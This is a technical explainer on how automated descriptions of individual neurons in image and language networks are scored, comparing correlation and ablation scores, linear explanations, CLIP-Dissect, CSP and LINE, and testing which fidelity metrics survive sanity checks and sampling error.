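Here a(x) is the real activation, and a hat marks a quantity after subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Perfect predictions score 1, and predictions unrelated to the activations score about 0. Multiplying every prediction by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to all of them, does not change the score.

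The toy neuron shows how the score is calculated. Its activations (5 for snow, 2 for dogs and 0 otherwise) have a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The table is for a hypothetical simulator that always recognises snow and dogs.

| Pictures | â | ŝ for "snow" | Product | ŝ for "dog" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow (2) | 2.33 | 3.00 | 7.00 | −1.00 | −2.33 |
| Dogs (10) | 0.33 | −0.33 | −0.11 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
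| Neither (8) | −1.00 | −0.33 | 0.33 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average over all 20 | | | 0.78 | | 0.33 |

The averages are the correlations given earlier for the two labels. Two pictures of snow account for most of the score for "snow", because their activations are so far above the mean. The eight pictures with neither snow nor dogs add more to the score for "dog" than the pictures of dogs do, because correctly predicting when the neuron is inactive also raises the score.

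Correlation ignores what the network does with the activation. The ablation score takes this into account by feeding the simulated activations into the network in place of the real ones. They first need the right scale, so the value that goes into the network is

c × s(x) + d,

with one scale c and one offset d for each neuron. The score is then

ablation score = 1 − (sum of |L_sim(x) − L(x)|) / (sum of |L_mean(x) − L(x)|).

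L is the network's normal loss on a picture, L_sim is the loss with the simulated activation, and L_mean is the loss when the neuron always outputs its mean. A perfect simulation scores 1, and predicting the mean for every picture scores 0. Bills and colleagues had used the same formula with the Jensen–Shannon divergence in place of the loss. This divergence compares all the output probabilities and doesn't require knowing the right answers. They considered ablation the better test but mostly reported correlation, which takes far less computation.

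There are two ways to choose c and d. Bills and colleagues used the line that best predicts the activations in the least-squares sense:

c = r × (standard deviation of a) / (standard deviation of s),

d = (mean of a) − c × (mean of s),

where r is the correlation. Oikarinen and Weng instead adjusted c and d step by step to maximize the ablation score itself on the validation pictures. This takes about 100 passes through the data per neuron and raises the scores by 15% to 50%, without changing the order of the methods.

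For the toy neuron, suppose that the change in loss is proportional to the error in the activation and equally so for every picture. Choosing the best c and d for each description then gives these scores:

| Prediction | Total error | Ablation score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (the mean) for every picture | 24 | 0 |
| 2 for every picture | 22 | 0.08 |
| Snow: 3 × snow + 2 | 16 | 0.33 |
| Dog: 2 × dog | 10 | 0.58 |
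| 5 × snow + 2 × dog | 0 | 1 |

The two scores rank the labels in opposite orders. Correlation depends on squared deviations, which give more weight to the few strong responses to snow, whereas the ablation score adds up absolute changes and so gives more weight to the more numerous dogs. The second row shows that even an uninformative description can get a small positive ablation score. A constant, which contains no information about the picture, scores 0.08 because the mean is not the constant that minimizes absolute error. This would not happen if c and d came from the least-squares line.

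### The 2024 comparison

Oikarinen and Weng scored five methods on the second-to-last layers of five networks. These included a ResNet-18 that recognises scenes from the Places365 dataset, a VGG-16 convolutional network trained on CIFAR-100 (a set of tiny photographs in 100 classes), and two vision transformers (ViTs) trained on ImageNet.

| Network | Network Dissection | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | Linear, labels | Linear, SigLIP |
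|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.124 | 0.092 | 0.187 | 0.292 | 0.377 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.204 | 0.156 | 0.221 | 0.339 | 0.437 |
| VGG-16 | – | – | 0.230 | 0.433 | 0.497 |
| ViT-B/16 | – | – | 0.172 | 0.324 | 0.349 |
| ViT-L/32 | – | – | 0.055 | 0.188 | 0.218 |

Network Dissection and MILAN need a grid of values for each neuron, so they have no scores for the last three networks, where each neuron in the tested layer outputs a single number. In every network, linear explanations from SigLIP score at least about twice as high as the best older method.

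The scores are low in absolute terms. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance that the predictions account for after the best scaling, so 0.377 corresponds to about 14%. The typical error shrinks by only about 7%, because it is proportional to the square root of the remaining variance, and the square root of 86% is about 93%. The explanation can also be used to guess which of two random pictures activates the neuron more. If the real and simulated activations both followed bell curves, the guess would be right 62% of the time, compared with 56% for CLIP-Dissect's label and 50% for chance. Real activations are skewed, so these percentages are only a rough guide.

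Scores vary more from neuron to neuron in the transformers than in the convolutional networks, which the averages don't show. Some transformer neurons score above 0.9, which Oikarinen and Weng never saw in a convolutional network, while others are barely predictable. If the margins they report are standard errors, the scores of individual neurons have a standard deviation of about 0.28 in ViT-B/16, compared with about 0.09 in ResNet-50. The average share of variance explained in ViT-B/16 would then be closer to 20% than to the 12% found by squaring the average score.

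About 5% of the neurons in that layer of ViT-B/16 and 7% in ViT-L/32 are dead, meaning they never activate noticeably. Leaving them out raises the SigLIP scores slightly, to 0.363 and 0.225. The comparison excludes a third transformer, ViT-L/16, because every neuron in its last block is dead. Deleting that block did not affect the model's accuracy.

Oikarinen and Weng also tried to describe single positions in the transformers' running totals. In the last block of ViT-B/16, these descriptions scored 0.146, far below the 0.349 for ordinary neurons. In the block before it, the gap was smaller (0.264 against 0.309). Their explanation, which also applies to BERT, is that nothing in the running totals encourages a concept to line up with a single position.

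Scores fall in the early layers for every method, and they fall most for the older methods. In the first stage of ResNet-50, linear explanations from SigLIP score 0.231, compared with 0.067 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.031 for Network Dissection. ResNet-18 shows the same pattern, with 0.257 for linear explanations and 0.060 for CLIP-Dissect. Even the linear explanations' scores correspond to only 5% to 7% of the variance.

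### Why the ablation scores are lower still

On the last stage of ResNet-50, the best ablation score was 0.073, while the older methods scored 0.022 at most. Oikarinen and Weng point out that Bills and colleagues also found ablation scores very close to 0 on random text for most neurons in GPT-2.

Most of the difference between 0.377 and 0.073 is a matter of scale. Suppose again that the change in loss is proportional to the error in the activation. With a correlation of r, the typical error is √(1 − r²) times what it would be if one always predicted the mean. The ablation score should then be about

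1 − √(1 − r²),

which is close to r²/2 when r is small. Halving the correlation therefore cuts the ablation score to about a quarter. The table compares this estimate with the measurements.

| Method | Correlation score | Estimated ablation score | Measured, least-squares c and d | Measured, optimized c and d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | 0.124 | 0.008 | 0.012 | 0.017 |
| MILAN | 0.092 | 0.004 | 0.009 | 0.014 |
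| CLIP-Dissect | 0.187 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.022 |
| Linear, labels | 0.292 | 0.044 | 0.033 | 0.043 |
| Linear, SigLIP | 0.377 | 0.074 | 0.060 | 0.073 |

The estimate is close for linear explanations, and Oikarinen and Weng found a clear quadratic relationship between the two scores across all the methods. The low ablation scores therefore mostly reflect the low correlations, and aren't evidence of a separate failure to capture what matters to the network. Even a correlation of 0.8 would correspond to an ablation score of only 0.4.

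The estimate is too low for MILAN and Network Dissection, partly because it uses the average correlation, and a few well-described neurons can considerably raise the average of the squared correlations. Optimizing c and d raises the score further, which may partly reflect a better constant, as in the toy example. This step accounts for a third of MILAN's score but only a sixth of the score for linear explanations from SigLIP, which lead by a factor of three with or without it.

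### Whether the comparison is fair

The correlation score favors linear explanations. The regression and the greedy search both aim to predict the whole range of activations, and the score measures almost the same thing on new pictures, whereas the three older methods look for whatever best matches the strongest activations. Using new pictures rules out the possibility that the weights merely fit quirks of the training pictures, but it does not remove the advantage of aiming at what the test measures. The score is a fair basis for choosing a method to predict activations in general, but a poor one for choosing a method to name what excites a neuron most.

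Testing on whole pictures also puts Network Dissection and MILAN at a disadvantage, because both describe regions within a picture. The disadvantage is probably greatest in early layers, where location matters most. MILAN's captions may be at a further disadvantage because Oikarinen and Weng calibrated the simulator on class names, which are mostly short nouns.

To check whether the similarity between the two SigLIP models had inflated the results, they repeated the ResNet-50 test with CLIP as the simulator.

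| Method | SigLIP as simulator | CLIP as simulator | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | 0.124 | 0.100 | −19% |
| MILAN | 0.092 | 0.079 | −14% |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.187 | 0.173 | −8% |
| Linear, labels | 0.292 | 0.255 | −13% |
| Linear, SigLIP | 0.377 | 0.296 | −22% |

Every score fell with CLIP as the simulator, which suggests that CLIP is a weaker simulator. Scores for explanations written with SigLIP fell the most. Their lead over explanations written from labels shrank from 0.085 to 0.042, so about half of it seems to come from the shared model family. In the scene-recognition network, about two-thirds of the lead disappeared. CLIP-Dissect's scores fell the least, perhaps because CLIP had chosen its labels. The overall ranking stayed the same, and linear explanations from labels, which no SigLIP model helped to write, still scored well above CLIP-Dissect.

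Linear explanations also use more concepts, typically four or five in ResNet-50, while CLIP-Dissect uses one. This cannot fully explain their higher scores, because in the two ImageNet transformers they average fewer than two concepts and still score two to four times as high as CLIP-Dissect. Many of the transformer explanations must consist of a single concept. The weight on a single concept cannot affect the correlation, so any advantage these explanations have comes from choosing a better concept.

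### Single-label methods of 2026

A more direct check is to limit linear explanations to one label. Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026) did this in *Contrastive Semantic Projection* when they compared linear explanations with their own method, CSP. Their examples show one concept per neuron for every method, which for linear explanations was presumably the one with the largest weight. All the methods chose from the same vocabulary, the class names of a larger version of ImageNet.

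CSP tries to separate what activates a neuron from whatever tends to appear beside it. It takes the 30 pictures that activate the neuron most and pairs each with the most similar picture, according to CLIP, on which the activation is below average. If p and q are CLIP's lists of numbers for the two pictures, both scaled to length 1, it calculates

v = p − γ(p·q)q,

where p·q is the similarity between the two lists and γ, between 0 and 1, controls how much of the shared content to remove. It averages these results, giving more weight to stronger activations, and picks the label that best matches the average. For one unit, whose top pictures nearly all showed spiders, other methods chose "spider" or "garden spider", while CSP chose "spider web". Pictures generated from the phrase "spider web" activated the unit far more. The subtraction can also go too far. For a unit that responded to elephants,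 the paired pictures showed other animals in the same habitat, and CSP chose "elephant tree", a plant.

Bouanani and colleagues tested the 200 most active units in each of ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and two sparse autoencoders trained on CLIP. The last column of the table gives the average activation on pictures generated from the label, as a share of the unit's highest activation in the dataset.

| Method | Correlation score | Activation on generated pictures |
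|---|---|---|
| SemanticLens (CLIP match to top pictures) | 0.233 | 36% |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.237 | 38% |
| CSP | 0.242 | 41% |
| Linear explanation, one label | 0.276 | 37% |

Linear explanations had the highest correlation in all four sets, and CSP did better on generated pictures. Bouanani and colleagues attribute the higher correlation to training linear explanations on the full activation range, which suits the correlation score. For one ResNet-50 neuron, the linear explanation gave "palm", while CSP gave "thatch palm", a narrower label that activated the neuron more.

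With one label per neuron, linear explanations scored 18% higher than CLIP-Dissect on ResNet-50. In 2024, linear explanations that combined several weighted concepts had scored twice as high as CLIP-Dissect. The two experiments used different neurons, vocabularies and calibration, but they suggest that most of the original lead on that network came from combining concepts and a smaller part from choosing better ones. The results are good evidence for describing neurons as weighted sums, but weaker evidence for using the regression to find a single label.

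The single-label version did not keep its lead on medical images. The test used 64 autoencoder units from a skin-lesion model, with candidate labels that GPT-5.2 wrote from contrasting sets of images. Linear explanations scored 0.185, CLIP-Dissect 0.229, and the gentler version of CSP (γ = 0.5) 0.253. Bouanani and colleagues suggest that the regression needed different settings and that each unit had too few non-zero activations to fit. The standard errors are about 0.02, so the order of the methods is uncertain, but a method that needs the full range of activations may do poorly when most activations are zero.

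*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) searches for a label by trial and error. A language model proposes a concept, an image generator draws five pictures of it, and the neuron's average activation on them becomes the concept's score. The language model uses the scores so far to propose the next concept. After ten rounds, it proposes a summary. For one neuron, the best starting label was "pool table", and the search found "weightlifting", whose pictures activated the neuron considerably more. A concept that the language model proposed during the search scored highest for about a quarter of the neurons.

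Zaigrajew and colleagues compared LINE with CLIP-Dissect, INVERT and DnD (which has a language model summarize captions of image crops), but not with linear explanations. On ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the correlation scores were 0.081 for LINE, 0.066 for DnD, 0.048 for INVERT and 0.033 for CLIP-Dissect. Scores are comparable only within each study, so LINE's 0.081 can't be compared with the 0.377 from 2024. CLIP-Dissect scored 0.187 on the same network in 2024 and 0.208 in the CSP experiment, so its score of 0.033 here suggests that Zaigrajew and colleagues calculated the simulation differently.

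One of those comparisons supports multi-concept descriptions. Joining LINE's three best concepts with "and" raised the average correlation across six networks from 0.047 to 0.072. Allowing INVERT three concepts instead of one raised its average from 0.024 to 0.051. Neither method used weights, so part of the benefit of a weighted sum may come from naming more concepts. The other main score in the LINE study is the chance that a generated picture activates the neuron more than a random one. For LINE, it rose only from 0.95 to 0.96. Because the generated pictures show the named concepts, this score provides little information about what else activates the neuron.

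### Why the scores are low

Oikarinen and Weng list three possible causes: the descriptions are not good enough, the simulator is not good enough, or the neurons have no simple description. They expect descriptions and simulators to improve but believe that much of the difficulty lies in the neurons.

Poor descriptions are clearly part of the problem with the older methods. On the same ResNet-50 neurons, with the same simulator, scores ranged from 0.092 to 0.377 depending only on the description. The descriptions could probably still be improved, since the greedy search leaves out suppressing concepts and any concept that adds less than 0.02. Scoring an explanation of unlimited length would show how much brevity lowers the score, but Oikarinen and Weng report no such result.

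The effect of a weak simulator is easy to estimate under one assumption. If the simulator's errors are unrelated to the neuron, then

score = (correlation with perfect judgements) × (the simulator's correlation with perfect judgements).

For example, if the simulator's accuracy were 0.7, an explanation that would score 0.54 with a perfect simulator would score 0.377. Nobody has measured the simulator's accuracy for these explanations, though people could measure it by simulating a sample of neurons themselves. The score can never exceed that accuracy, so the transformer neurons that score above 0.9 show that SigLIP judges at least some concepts very accurately. It may be much less accurate on the textures and shapes that matter in early layers, where it also has no information about location.

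The best evidence that the neurons themselves are part of the problem comes from running the same test on other directions in activation space. Bills and colleagues searched GPT-2 for directions that GPT-4 could describe well. According to Atkinson and Feucht, these directions scored 0.718 on average in layer 10, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons, on a mixture of top-activating and random text. The same models wrote and simulated both sets of descriptions, so weak models cannot explain the gap. However, the search optimized the directions for this score, so 0.718 shows what is possible rather than typical.

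Sparse autoencoders, which are not optimized for the score, give similar evidence. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) found autoencoder units much more interpretable than neurons in language models, even when it kept only the most active neurons. In the CSP experiment, single-label linear explanations scored 0.344 for one autoencoder but only 0.262 for the other, compared with about 0.25 for neurons in the two ResNets. This comparison is loose because the autoencoders came from a different network. DUNE allows a closer comparison within a single layer, where splitting the neurons raised the score of a one-concept description from 0.10 to 0.34.

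Most neurons therefore seem to lack an accurate description that uses only one or a few concepts, though a longer description might still be accurate. In the 2024 comparison, VGG-16 has the highest scores and the longest explanations, which Oikarinen and Weng take as a sign that its neurons are polysemantic. The activations of such a neuron can be fairly predictable even if the neuron is hard to sum up in a phrase.

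## Which fidelity scores can be trusted

Researchers use several scores besides correlation to measure fidelity, and the choice of score can change which description ranks highest. When Bouanani and colleagues compared single-label methods, linear explanations had the highest correlation, but CSP's labels did better on generated pictures. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, by Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, tests the scores themselves by checking whether each one drops when a correct description is replaced with a deliberately worse one.

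### Two lists of numbers

Nearly all of these scores compare two lists. The first list, a, holds the neuron's activation on each input in the probing dataset. The second, c, records how far the description applies to each input, usually as the probability that the concept is present. Every score is then some function of the two:

score = s(a, c).

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng expressed the evaluations from 19 studies in this form, including those of Network Dissection, INVERT and Bills and colleagues. The studies differ in the function s, called the metric, and in the source of c, which can be dataset labels, human raters, a model such as SigLIP, or the prompts used to generate new inputs.

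Some evaluations don't fit the framework. For example, Hernandez and colleagues scored MILAN's captions by their similarity to human-written captions, which assumes that each neuron has one correct description. The framework also leaves out descriptions of a neuron's effect on the output.

Many metrics need yes-or-no values, so a neuron usually counts as active on a fixed top fraction of inputs, such as 5%, and a concept counts as present if its probability is at least 0.5.

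### A neuron that responds to pets

Perhaps the most common way to check a label is to show people a neuron's top-activating examples and ask whether the label fits them. This measures only recall:

recall = (active inputs that show the concept) / (all active inputs).

Precision has the same numerator but a different denominator:

precision = (active inputs that show the concept) / (all inputs that show the concept).

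These names follow from treating the description as a prediction of the activation. Papers that treat the neuron as a detector of the concept swap them.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* illustrates the difference with six pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron is active on the dogs and the cat, so the correct label is "pet".

| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
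|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall gives "pet" and "animal" the same score because it doesn't count the three animals that leave the neuron inactive. Precision gives "pet", "dog" and "cat" the same score. Only IoU gives the correct label a higher score than all the others.

Overly specific and overly general labels are both common. A label is too specific if it covers only one meaning of a polysemantic neuron, such as "snow" for a neuron that also responds to dogs. The label "bird" is too general for a neuron that responds only to flying birds.

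### Missing and extra labels

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng turned these two errors into tests. Both start from a list c that is correct for the neuron, or the best match available, and change it in a way that should lower the score. The missing-labels test removes each positive label with probability one half, which imitates a description that is too specific. The extra-labels test adds positive labels to random inputs until there are about twice as many, which imitates a description that is too general.

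They rescaled each metric to run from 0 to 1 and counted a fall of more than 0.001 as a decrease. To pass, a metric had to decrease for more than 90% of neurons in each test. They ran the tests on real units from eight settings in image and language models, and on simulated neurons that match a concept perfectly. The table gives the results on real units for 11 of the 18 metrics.

| Metric | Score fell, missing labels | Score fell, extra labels | Passes |
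|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | Yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | Yes |
| AUPRC | 96% | 99% | Yes |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | Yes |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | Yes |
| Recall | 99% | 0% | No |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | No |
| AUC, as in INVERT | 53% | 100% | No |
| Mean activation difference | 60% | 99% | No |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | No |
| Correlation, half of inputs from the top | 88% | 60% | No |

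F1 combines precision and recall. It equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so it ranks descriptions in the same order as IoU. AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is the average precision as recall rises from 0 to 1. Moving a threshold through the values in c traces the curve. Mean activation difference is the average activation on inputs with the concept minus the average on inputs without it.

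Only the first five metrics in the table pass. Two others, including the score that MILAN and CLIP-Dissect use to choose descriptions, gave inconclusive results.

Most of the failures come from rare concepts. Suppose a neuron is active on exactly the 50 pictures of one ImageNet class, out of 50,000. The next table shows how its scores change when the label list loses 25 of those pictures or gains 50 wrong ones.

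| Metric | Correct labels | Half missing | Doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.999 |
| AUC, as in INVERT | 1 | 0.99975 | 0.75 |
| IoU | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| F1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Accuracy hardly changes, because almost all the pictures neither show the concept nor activate the neuron, and both label lists correctly leave those out. INVERT's AUC compares pictures that have the label with pictures that don't. If 25 pictures that should have the label are left out, they join nearly 50,000 others without it and make no visible difference to the score. This is why the narrow formula for vehicles got a higher AUC in the INVERT example earlier.

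Correlation doesn't have this problem, because it drops substantially however rare the concept is. If the neuron is active on a fraction p of the inputs, doubling the number of positive labels lowers the correlation from 1 to √((1 − 2p) / (2 − 2p)), which approaches 0.71 as p approaches zero.

One of the datasets, a collection of bird photographs, supports this explanation. Each concept used in the tests appears in at least 5% of the photographs, and INVERT's AUC passed both tests for every unit.

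Real overly general labels follow a pattern, unlike labels added at random, so Oikarinen, Yan and Weng repeated the extra-labels test with real broader categories from WordNet, and the missing-labels test with real narrower ones. They call the results essentially identical. No metric switched between failing and passing, although some failing metrics changed a lot, with one variant of accuracy rising from 0% to 65%.

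F1 and IoU are less dependable than they look from their averages. In the missing-labels test on the output neurons of a scene-recognition network, each fell for only 57% of neurons, while correlation fell for 99%. The activation threshold may be the cause. If only five of a class's 100 pictures exceed the threshold, IoU starts at 0.05, and removing half of the labels lowers it to about 0.048, a difference small enough for chance to hide easily.

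### Why sampling from the top spoils correlation

Correlation fails the extra-labels test when half the test inputs are ones that activate the neuron most strongly. Bills and colleagues used such a mixture for language models because simulating every token in a large dataset with GPT-4 would have been too expensive. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* imitated this with 25 inputs from the top 0.2% and 25 random ones.

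For the neuron that is active on 50 of 50,000 pictures, the 50 wrong labels all fall on pictures that don't activate it. The 25 top pictures can't include any of these, and the 25 random ones include at least one only about 2.5% of the time. Otherwise the score stays the same, although half of the labels are now wrong. In tests on simulated neurons, the score fell in 2.7% of trials at this frequency, close to the predicted 2.5%, compared with 93% for a concept present in a tenth of the inputs.

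Taking extra samples from the top can be reasonable, since random samples contain very few examples of a rare concept. The evaluator can correct for the oversampling by weighting each sampled input by the number of inputs it represents. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) looked for ways to make human evaluation affordable without losing accuracy.

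Language-model researchers still rely on similar samples. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* cites a 2024 critique which found that automated scores depend too much on recall, so broad descriptions score well even when they are inaccurate. *DECODE* (2026) takes 20 activating examples for each sparse autoencoder unit, five from each quarter of its activation range, which is better than using only the strongest activations. But its three metrics measure how well a description separates activating examples from random non-activating ones. If a unit responds to dogs, few random passages will mention any animal, so "animals" could score almost as well as "dogs".

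### Neurons with a known function

The missing-labels and extra-labels tests show which metrics to avoid, but not which of the others works best. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng compared the others on units whose function is known, mostly output neurons, which training assigns to a particular class or token.

An ImageNet classifier has 1,000 output neurons and 1,000 class names, so there are a million possible neuron-name pairs, of which 1,000 are correct. Each metric scored every pair, and AUPRC measures how well those scores separate correct pairs from incorrect ones. It is 1 if every correct pair scores higher than every incorrect pair, and close to 0 for guessing. The table gives each metric's average AUPRC over ten settings.

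| Metric | Average result |
|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.877 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.867 |
| AUPRC | 0.841 |
| F1 and IoU | 0.814 |
| Precision | 0.804 |
| AUC, as in INVERT | 0.757 |
| Mean activation difference | 0.695 |
| Recall | 0.672 |
| Correlation, half of inputs from the top | 0.661 |

Recall's scores differed greatly between settings, which its average doesn't show. With only the 1,000 ImageNet classes to choose from, it scored 0.999, because no label on the list was too general. Adding broader categories, with a matching unit for each, lowered its score to 0.08. Mean activation difference fell from 0.999 to 0.19, but correlation only fell from almost 1 to 0.94. A metric can therefore score well because the test leaves out the wrong labels it would favor.

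Correlation did best with exact labels. In the three settings where SigLIP estimated the labels, AUPRC did better each time, for example scoring 0.751 to correlation's 0.703 when the broader categories were included. This is relevant to linear explanations because Oikarinen and Weng also used SigLIP as their simulator. Correlation was still a close second or better than most alternatives in these settings. The result therefore weakens the case for using correlation alone, but doesn't undermine their comparison.

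Cosine similarity has a more serious flaw, which is that adding a constant to a neuron's activations changes the score. It is the same as correlation except that it doesn't first subtract the means. When Oikarinen, Yan and Weng added 1 to every activation in the bird model, cosine similarity dropped from 0.90 to 0.04, while no other metric changed. The next layer can absorb such a constant into its own biases, so the constant is irrelevant to the neuron's function. Many neurons in ResNet-50 have a constant of this kind, so correlation is the safer choice.

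Neurons in the middle of a network may behave differently from output neurons. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* likewise argues that tests on the final layer can't establish whether descriptions of the layer before it are accurate. The ranking of metrics is therefore less certain than the failures in the earlier tests. Those failures follow mostly from arithmetic and also appeared in hidden layers.

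### The bias of generated images

Many recent studies test a neuron's label by generating pictures of the concept it names and measuring how strongly they activate the neuron. The list c contains 1 for each generated picture and 0 for each ordinary picture used for comparison. But some of the ordinary pictures also show the concept, so c has missing labels.

Researchers usually pair generated pictures with metrics that missing labels hardly affect, such as INVERT's AUC or the mean activation difference. This is sensible, since gaps in c would otherwise lower a good label's score. But these metrics also can't detect when a label is too specific. Generated pictures of dogs, of poodles and of pets in general would all activate the pets neuron, so all three labels could get a nearly perfect score.

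Bouanani and colleagues use both of the usual scores for generated pictures, and describe an AUC close to 1 as a sign of strong specificity. Such an AUC shows that the neuron responds more to pictures of the labelled concept than to random pictures, but not that the label covers everything the neuron responds to. For one neuron, their method chose "thatch palm" and the linear explanation chose "palm". The higher activation for thatch palms is evidence that they are a good example of what excites the neuron, but "palm" could still be the better description, because other palms might activate the neuron too. The correlation on real pictures can help detect a label that is too narrow.

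Tests that use generated text have the same problem. *SAEExplainer* (2026) uses much the same input-based test as Gur-Arieh and colleagues, in which texts written to fit the description only have to activate the unit more than neutral texts do. A description would pass easily even if it covered only one narrow part of what the unit responds to, or if the texts written to fit it raised the activation only slightly.

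One remedy is to measure precision on generated inputs and recall on existing ones, then combine them into F1, as Huang and colleagues did for language models in 2023. Another is to have a model judge whether the concept is present in every picture, generated or not. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* also tried averaging pairs of metrics with opposite weaknesses. Several pairs passed both tests on simulated neurons, but their scores can depend heavily on the labels. Recall combined with INVERT's AUC scored 0.89 on neurons with known functions when the labels were exact, and 0.01 when they came from SigLIP.

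### From single concepts to weighted sums

Both sanity tests used yes-or-no labels for one concept at a time, but a weighted sum predicts a different activation for each combination of concepts. It can include the right concepts with the wrong weights, an error that neither test covers.

The toy neuron, whose activation is 5 × snow + 2 × dog, shows how the metrics behave in this case. In the last column, the neuron counts as active whenever its activation is above zero.

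| Explanation | Correlation | F1, IoU and AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × snow + 2 × dog | 1 | 1 |
| 50 × snow + 20 × dog | 1 | 1 |
| 10 × snow + 2 × dog | 0.94 | 1 |
| 1 × snow + 1 × dog | 0.82 | 1 |
| 2 × snow + 5 × dog | 0.55 | 1 |

F1, IoU and AUPRC were designed for yes-or-no questions, and here they give every explanation a perfect score. A higher threshold would expose some errors, but no single threshold can test the whole activation range. Of the metrics that passed, only correlation and cosine similarity use the full activations, but cosine similarity has the problem with constants.

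Correlation does fall when relative weights are wrong, but only slightly if the wrongly weighted concept is rare. Suppose a neuron's activation is exactly 2 × dog + 2 × ocarina, with dogs in an eighth of the pictures and ocarinas in one in a thousand, independently of each other. Halving the weight of "ocarina" lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.999. Leaving out ocarinas lowers it to 0.995, and giving them a weight of −2 lowers it to 0.98. On the 0-to-1 scale of the sanity tests, halving the weight lowers the score by only 0.0006, which is too little to count as a decrease. Correlation passes these tests for rare concepts because the neuron in them responds only to the rare concept, whereas here dogs account for most of the variation in activation.

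Correlation and the ablation score don't depend on the overall scale of the predictions, so neither can show that 50 × snow + 20 × dog predicts activations ten times too high.

A sanity test for weighted sums would therefore have to detect explanations whose concepts are right but whose weights are too equal, too unequal or of the wrong sign, including for rare concepts. If readers should take the weights literally, it would also have to detect a wrong scale. No metric could separate explanations that make identical predictions, like 2 × dog and 2 × pet in the earlier example, without pictures on which their predictions differ.

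### How far a measured score can be from the true one

Even a good metric gives only an estimate, because the probing dataset is a sample. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculated how large the error can be. Training looks for a network that matches human labels, and they treat labelling a neuron as the reverse, a search for a human concept that matches part of a network. This lets them adapt standard results about how well a trained model does on new data to neuron descriptions.

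Suppose the vocabulary contains N concepts and the probing dataset contains n inputs drawn at random. For accuracy, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the measured and true scores of every concept differ by no more than

√( ln(2N/δ) / (2n) ).

The bound has to hold for all N concepts at once because the search picks the highest measured score, which may be high partly by luck. It also means the chosen concept's true score can be lower than the best concept's by at most twice the bound.

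With 50,000 pictures, 20,000 concepts and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.012. Cutting the vocabulary to 1,000 concepts lowers it only to 0.010, so vocabulary size makes little difference.

Other metrics depend on fewer pictures. For IoU, n is the number of pictures that show the concept or activate the neuron. Suppose a neuron is active on 250 pictures and a concept appears in 50, 25 of which activate the neuron. The IoU is 25/275, or 0.09, but the bound on its error is 0.16. For INVERT's AUC, a concept this rare gives a bound of 0.37. Actual errors are usually smaller than these worst-case bounds, but for rare concepts the bounds guarantee very little.

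Yan and colleagues checked the theory with simulated neurons and concepts. The sampling error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs, so halving it takes about four times as many inputs. Accuracy had the smallest error for both common and rare concepts. Yan and colleagues suggest using such results to choose a metric, but a small sampling error is not enough to justify the choice. Accuracy is easy to estimate for rare concepts largely because it is close to 1 for almost any rare label, which is also why it fails the sanity tests.

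They have no formula for the error in correlation, but in their experiments it also shrank at about the 1/√n rate, both on simulated data and on ResNet-50's output neurons.

The theory assumes a finite list of candidate explanations, but the weights in a linear explanation can take any value. Rounding the weights would make the list finite but very long. The number of candidates matters less if the final score comes from separate test pictures, as it did for Oikarinen and Weng, because the evaluator then tests only one finished explanation per neuron. The theory also defines the "true" score as the score on unlimited inputs of the same kind, so its bound doesn't cover a change of dataset, like the one that altered what BERT's neurons appeared to mean.

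### Sets of candidate concepts

Yan and colleagues also propose reporting several candidate concepts when the data don't clearly favour one. Their method, Bootstrap Explanation, draws 100 new datasets from the probing dataset. Each is the same size as the original, but some pictures appear more than once and others not at all. A labelling method such as CLIP-Dissect then labels the neuron once for each dataset. The final set contains the most frequent labels, added in order until together they account for at least 95 of the 100 runs.

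The method guarantees that the set probably contains the right concept. If the right concept were missing, at least 95 runs must have chosen a wrong one, which is very unlikely if each run is usually right. The guarantee holds only if the right concept is in the vocabulary and its true score exceeds every other concept's by a fixed margin.

Those conditions are hard to meet. With 50,000 pictures, the 1,198 concepts in Broden and accuracy as the metric, the margin would have to be about 0.02 to keep a single run's chance of error below 5%. But two concepts that each appear in one picture in a thousand can't differ in accuracy by more than 0.002. The margin between near-synonyms may be almost zero, and a polysemantic neuron has no single right concept. The proof also assumes the 100 runs are independent, but they all reuse the same pictures. If the original dataset is misleading, most of the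 runs could make the same mistake.

The sets are still useful for measuring stability. The table shows how often the most frequent label appeared and how many labels it took to cover 90% of the runs, averaged over neurons.

| Network | CLIP-Dissect, top label | CLIP-Dissect, labels needed | Network Dissection, top label | Network Dissection, labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 67% | 3.1 | 79% | 2.1 |
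| ViT-B/16 | 51% | 5.9 | 91% | 1.3 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 54% | 5.6 | 28% | 7.0 |

On ResNet-50, CLIP-Dissect's most frequent label changed in about a third of the runs, even though each dataset was a reshuffled version of the same pictures. Network Dissection was more stable on that network but had the lower correlation score in the 2024 comparison, so a method's labels can be stable and still poor.

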